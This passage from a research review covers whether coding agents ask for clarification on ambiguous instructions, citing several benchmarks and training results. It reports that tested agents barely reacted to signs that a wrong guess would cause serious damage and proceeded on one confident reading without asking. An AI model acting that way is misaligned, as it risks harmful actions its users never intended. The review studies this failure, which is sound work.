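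The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested barely adjusted to signs that a mistake would do serious damage. The two experiments used different agents and tasks, but together they suggest that models may take the user's time into account more readily than the damage from a wrong guess. An agent that has already settled on one reading of an instruction assigns it a probability close to 1, so it has little reason to ask for clarification, however high the stakes.

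Training can improve the decision to ask, but a high rate of asking isn't evidence of good judgement. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, therefore reports both. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included complete instructions, the agent judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Some other methods asked about as often but were much worse at recognising when they needed to. In *Ambig-SWE*, only Claude Sonnet 4 (89%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) were good at telling vague descriptions from complete ones.

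Preparing for both readings of an unclear instruction remains largely untested. *AM-Bench*, *LHAW* and the maintenance jobs in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* each check for one intended result, so they can't measure whether an agent prepares a second version only when it is worth the effort.
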